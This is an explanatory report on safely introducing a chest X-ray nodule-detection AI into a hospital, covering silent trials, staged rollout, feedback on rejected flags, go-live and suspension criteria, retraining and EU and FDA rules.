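Radiologists who have passed the hospital's tests have worked only on old, selected X-rays. Before clinical use, the hospital can run the model on current patients without letting its output affect their care. This is called silent running, a silent trial or shadow mode. *STEP* (2026), a paper on silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. There is no agreed method yet. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project is still developing guidance, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory.

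A hospital that ran the model silently to settle its threshold can leave it running while clinicians train.

### What current patients add

A silent run shows how many flags to expect with current patients and machines. Suppose the hospital with the invented nodule finder takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year, or about 96 a week. At the expected rate of 18%, the model would flag about 17 X-rays a week. After four weeks, the measured flag rate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Reducing that to two points would take about 15 weeks in total.

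Live running also exposes faults unrelated to the model's accuracy. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 study in Aberdeen in which the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those in the study, never reached the AI because an old coding error ended mammographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. A test on stored images would not have revealed this error. The AI also left 1,260 examinations unread because they met its exclusion criteria.

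This kind of fault is dangerous if an X-ray the model never received looks the same on screen as one it didn't flag. With the nodule finder, an unflagged X-ray has about a 1% chance of coming from a patient with a nodule, while an unanalysed one still has the original 10% chance. The screen should therefore show "not analysed" whenever the model has produced no result.

Some problems are too rare to appear in a few weeks. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends testing the model during this stage on deliberately difficult images, such as those with severe metal artefacts.

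### A silent run at 12 London sites

Kelly and colleagues' mammography trial, a well-documented example, ran from late November 2023 to early February 2024 and included 9,266 cases. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Can we use an artificial intelligence system to improve the quality* (2022), lists mainly practical questions, such as how quickly results came back, how often the system failed and whether it excluded the right cases. The median time from screening to a completed AI reading was 17.7 minutes, compared with about two days for the first human reading.

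The researchers made the thresholds stricter after about two weeks because the model was recalling too many women. At the first service, they based this decision on data from only 1,358 women. That was enough because the model's recall rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than the human reader's, and the margin of error was less than two points.

During the trial, the human benchmark at the first service, the first reader's recall rate, rose from 3.8% before the correction to 4.7% after it. Without that rise, the model's corrected rate would still have exceeded the reader's by more than the two points allowed. A hospital that uses its own clinicians as the benchmark should average their rate over several months.

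The researchers learned much less about missed cancers in two months. The first service had only 23 screen-detected cancers in the whole trial. If a model found 20 of 23, its true sensitivity could be from about 66% to 97%. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in one subgroup of women would take 150 to 200 cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

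They also found obstacles outside the model. Eight of the nine screening services they interviewed relied on paper to move cases from one reader to the next. The national screening software couldn't automatically store the AI's results, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI didn't supply.

### What a silent run can't show

Nobody acts on a model's output during a silent run, so the run can't show what clinicians would do with that output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run can't directly establish any saving in workload or reporting time either. In a silent run, all of the mammography model's correct early warnings would have counted in its favour, but readers in the AIMS arbitration study overruled most of them.

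Outcomes are also hard to interpret. If only the silent model flags a patient, that patient will probably not have a CT scan, so a correct flag can look like a false alarm. *The silent trial*, which describes a model for blocked kidneys, counted a blockage as present if the patient had surgery. It acknowledges that surgery also depends on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgement.

The hospital needs a rule for when to review silent flags, because some may point to nodules the radiologist missed. If a reviewer checks the flags within days, those patients can still have a timely CT, but the silent run then affects their care. Waiting until the end of the run keeps the review from influencing the comparison but delays follow-up for some patients. A hospital whose main purpose is to treat patients safely should review the flags promptly and record which patients were affected.

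### A staged start

The hospital can first show the model's output to a few radiologists who have passed the tests. For the first three months, each one records her own reading before the software shows her the output. Several radiologists interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong already worked in this order. They read the X-ray, formed an opinion, looked at the AI's output and then went back to the image. Many wanted to be able to switch the output on and off.

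Recording the first reading takes time. One developer in the same interviews warned that one extra click becomes 100 clicks for a doctor who does the task 100 times. The radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day on average, so one keypress per X-ray for "nodule", "no nodule" or "unsure" seems tolerable for a limited period. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether this step improves decisions in routine work. Its surest benefit is that the hospital can tell whether a radiologist had already reached the same conclusion as the model or changed their reading to follow its flag.

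A second radiologist then reviews the disagreements without knowing who made the original decision. With about 17 flags a week, the department has time to review every flag that a radiologist dismissed. It should also review X-rays on which the radiologist reported a nodule and the model didn't. Once the pattern is clear, reviewing a random sample is enough.

This review can also give clinicians feedback on the flags they dismissed, which they rarely get in ordinary care. Each year, about 20 patients with a nodule would score just above the nodule finder's threshold. Someone should check the later scans and reports of patients whose flags were dismissed and tell the clinicians what they find. A monthly summary is probably better than a message after every case, because experiments on rare targets suggest that repeatedly hearing that patients are healthy makes people more reluctant to report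 a finding.

Radiologists also learn about the model from ordinary use. The 11 interviewed had all used AI for chest X-rays for four years. They described rechecking its weak points and working faster where it had been reliable. Working faster is risky because radiologists get no warning when the model fails to flag a nodule. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct results may stop checking behind the heart, where the nodule finder is weak. Participants also thought that less experienced readers relied on AI more readily, and one said that some doctors accept wrong output because they are afraid to disagree with it. The reviewers should therefore pay particular attention to cases where junior staff changed their minds.

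### What happens to rejected flags

Speakers at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026 discussed adding a "reject AI" function to PACS, the system in which radiologists view images. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that Peter Mildenberger is piloting the function. Another speaker, Sergey Morozov, insisted that somebody must check what radiologists reject. Some audience members worried that a hospital could use a recorded disagreement with the AI against them.

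Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, answered that trends matter more than single cases. He argued that the AI has a problem if a whole department consistently disagrees with it, but that if one radiologist is always the outlier, the problem may be the radiologist. This is a reasonable first guess if there are enough cases. Suppose six radiologists share the nodule finder's 900 flags a year. Each sees about 12 a month, and one who rejects six of them could have a true rejection rate anywhere from 21% to 79%. Over a year, the margin of error falls to about eight points either way.

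A high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the clinicians or the model. Half of the nodule finder's flags are false alarms, so a department that rejected 45% of them could be doing well. The department needs to know its usual rejection rate before it can tell when something has changed.

The form also has to collect more than "right" or "wrong", which developers told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong was not enough. But both groups wanted feedback to take very little effort. The platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* records whether the clinician agrees, a corrected label, the reason for any uncertainty, a note on image quality and what the clinician did next. For the nodule finder, a rejection button with a short menu of causes, such as "nipple shadow" or "ECG lead", would let clinicians explain most rejections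 in two clicks.

A rejection button records nothing when a radiologist wrongly accepts a flag, or when she and the model miss the same nodule. Those errors can be found only through CT results, later X-rays or a second reading.

### Written conditions for going live

Hospitals can set conditions for clinical use in advance, then check them to decide whether to start. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), Anthony Kelly (not the Kelly who led the mammography trial) proposes treating trust as a small set of testable promises. By "contract" he means an agreement about professional duties and governance that does not determine who is legally liable.

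He proposes three promises:

- **Reliability:** the model's performance and probabilities match what happens to patients.
- **Scope and equity:** the vendor states whom the model is for, and it works about equally well across those groups.
- **Shift and uncertainty:** the model signals greater uncertainty when cases differ from those it learned from.

For each promise, he specifies the evidence required, what counts as a breach and what happens after one. The vendor or developer produces the evidence, and the health system's governance body and clinical safety officer verify it. They repeat the check every year and whenever the model or the patient population changes. A breach can lead to the model being recalibrated, retrained or suspended.

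The proposal leaves two gaps for a hospital that wants to teach a threshold. It defines a breach as a "material" departure from the model's validated performance but leaves the size to each hospital, because many of the measures have no accepted limit. All of its listed evidence also concerns the model and its documents. The hospital can add a promise about the readers. For the nodule finder, the conditions might be:

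| Promise | Condition for starting | Breach after starting |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | At least 85% sensitivity and specificity on local cases; 16–20% of X-rays flagged in the silent run | Fewer than 14% or more than 22% flagged over four weeks |
| Scope and equity | Separate results for men and women, and for rooms 1 and 2 | Sensitivity in any group more than ten points below the overall figure |
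| Shift and uncertainty | X-rays from other machines show "not analysed" | Any such X-ray receives a score |
| Readers | Each user has a perceived threshold between 0.25 and 0.35 | Anyone untested reads with the output visible |

The reader condition is the pass mark from the prediction test. The limits on flags allow for chance variation. Even if nothing changed, the share flagged over four weeks would fall outside 14% to 22% about once every year and a half. A single breach should prompt an investigation, but it isn't a reason to switch the model off.

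### Who decides and what stops use

A committee should decide whether to start clinical use, since the decision involves clinical, technical and financial judgements. Morozov told the European congress that such a committee needs the power to read reports, withdraw a model and launch new training. The person who ran the training shouldn't be the only one to certify that it worked.

Stopping has to be faster. The hospital can let one named person, such as the head of chest radiology, suspend the model on the same day, and leave the decision to restart to the committee. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer* advises clinics to define such exit criteria before they start. For the nodule finder, any of these could justify immediate suspension:

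- The software attaches a result to the wrong patient.
- The vendor installs a new version without telling the hospital.
- The number of flags doubles in a week. Chance alone would almost never raise it from 17 to 34.
- A patient comes to serious harm, and the model's output may have contributed.

Everyone who reads X-rays needs to know at once that the model is off. Otherwise, they may take the lack of flags as reassurance.

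### When to train again

Some changes make part of what clinicians have learned out of date. The hospital should first find out how much has changed, because a small correction may need only a new briefing page.

| Change | Check first | Then train |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Rescore all 160 cases and run the new version silently | Everyone, on cases that gained or lost a flag |
| New threshold | Count the X-rays that gain or lose a flag | Everyone, on X-rays that score between the old and new thresholds |
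| New X-ray machine or software | Run the model silently on its images | Everyone, if the model flags differently |
| New staff | Whether they have used another threshold or product | The newcomer, with the full course and tests |
| Drift in overrule rates | Whether the model, the patients or the readers changed | Depends on the cause |

A new version of the model can move the operating point even if the threshold stays at 0.30, so checking the number on the briefing page isn't enough. New imaging machines can also move it. In Kelly and colleagues' past cases, the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer.

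After changing the threshold, the hospital should compare a radiologist's retest result with her earlier result as well as with the pass mark. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 and accepts perceived thresholds from 0.30 to 0.40. A radiologist who still expects 0.30 would be at the edge of the accepted range, so she would pass about half the time.

To find out why overrule rates have drifted, the hospital can first rerun stored X-rays through the model. If the scores differ from the original ones, the software has changed. If the scores are the same but the model is flagging a different share of new X-rays, the images or the patients have probably changed. If the scores and the share flagged are both unchanged, the hospital should retest the readers.

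A falling override rate deserves as much attention as a rising one. If radiologists used to overrule 45% of the nodule finder's flags and now overrule 20%, they are accepting at least 30 false alarms in every 100 flags, because half of the flags are still false alarms. The drop may look like growing acceptance of the model.

### What the rules require

The European Union has weakened its general rule on AI training and postponed the stricter rules for medical devices. Its AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that duty in July 2026. Providers (such as vendors) and deployers (such as hospitals) must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

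The duties on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated medical devices, for which Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the new starting date as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The main duties are in two articles:

- Article 14 concerns the provider. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias.
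- Article 26 concerns the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Many products may remain exempt from these duties for longer. A system already in use before August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission can also limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for medical devices where device law already gives equivalent protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

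The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places its labelling requirements on the manufacturer. Its 2020 rule for medical image analyzers, which include software for finding lung nodules on X-rays, requires the label to describe the intended users and training in how to read with the device, and to warn of situations in which the software may fail. A hospital can use this information in its briefing, but the rule doesn't require hospitals to test their clinicians.

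The FDA also lets manufacturers plan changes to a model in advance. According to Anthony Kelly's summary, these plans should set performance tests and acceptance criteria for each modification. A new version could meet every criterion and still flag different borderline cases from the version clinicians know. The hospital's contract should require the vendor to give notice of every update.

Professional guidance, such as the American College of Radiology's practice parameter, comes closer to what a hospital needs because it links local testing to training. Awais and Rehman describe two of the College's programmes, one that sets a quality framework for imaging AI and one that monitors how models perform in use. In Britain, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a hospital service first ran its AI in shadow mode,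 in line with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. The service used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents.

None of these rules or guidelines appears to require proof that clinicians know a model's threshold. Article 26 comes closest, because it requires a hospital to judge who is competent to oversee the model, but it doesn't say how. A radiologist could attend every required course and still believe that the nodule finder's threshold is 0.42. A hospital that keeps each reader's prediction-test results would at least have some evidence to show a regulator who asked how it had judged competence.
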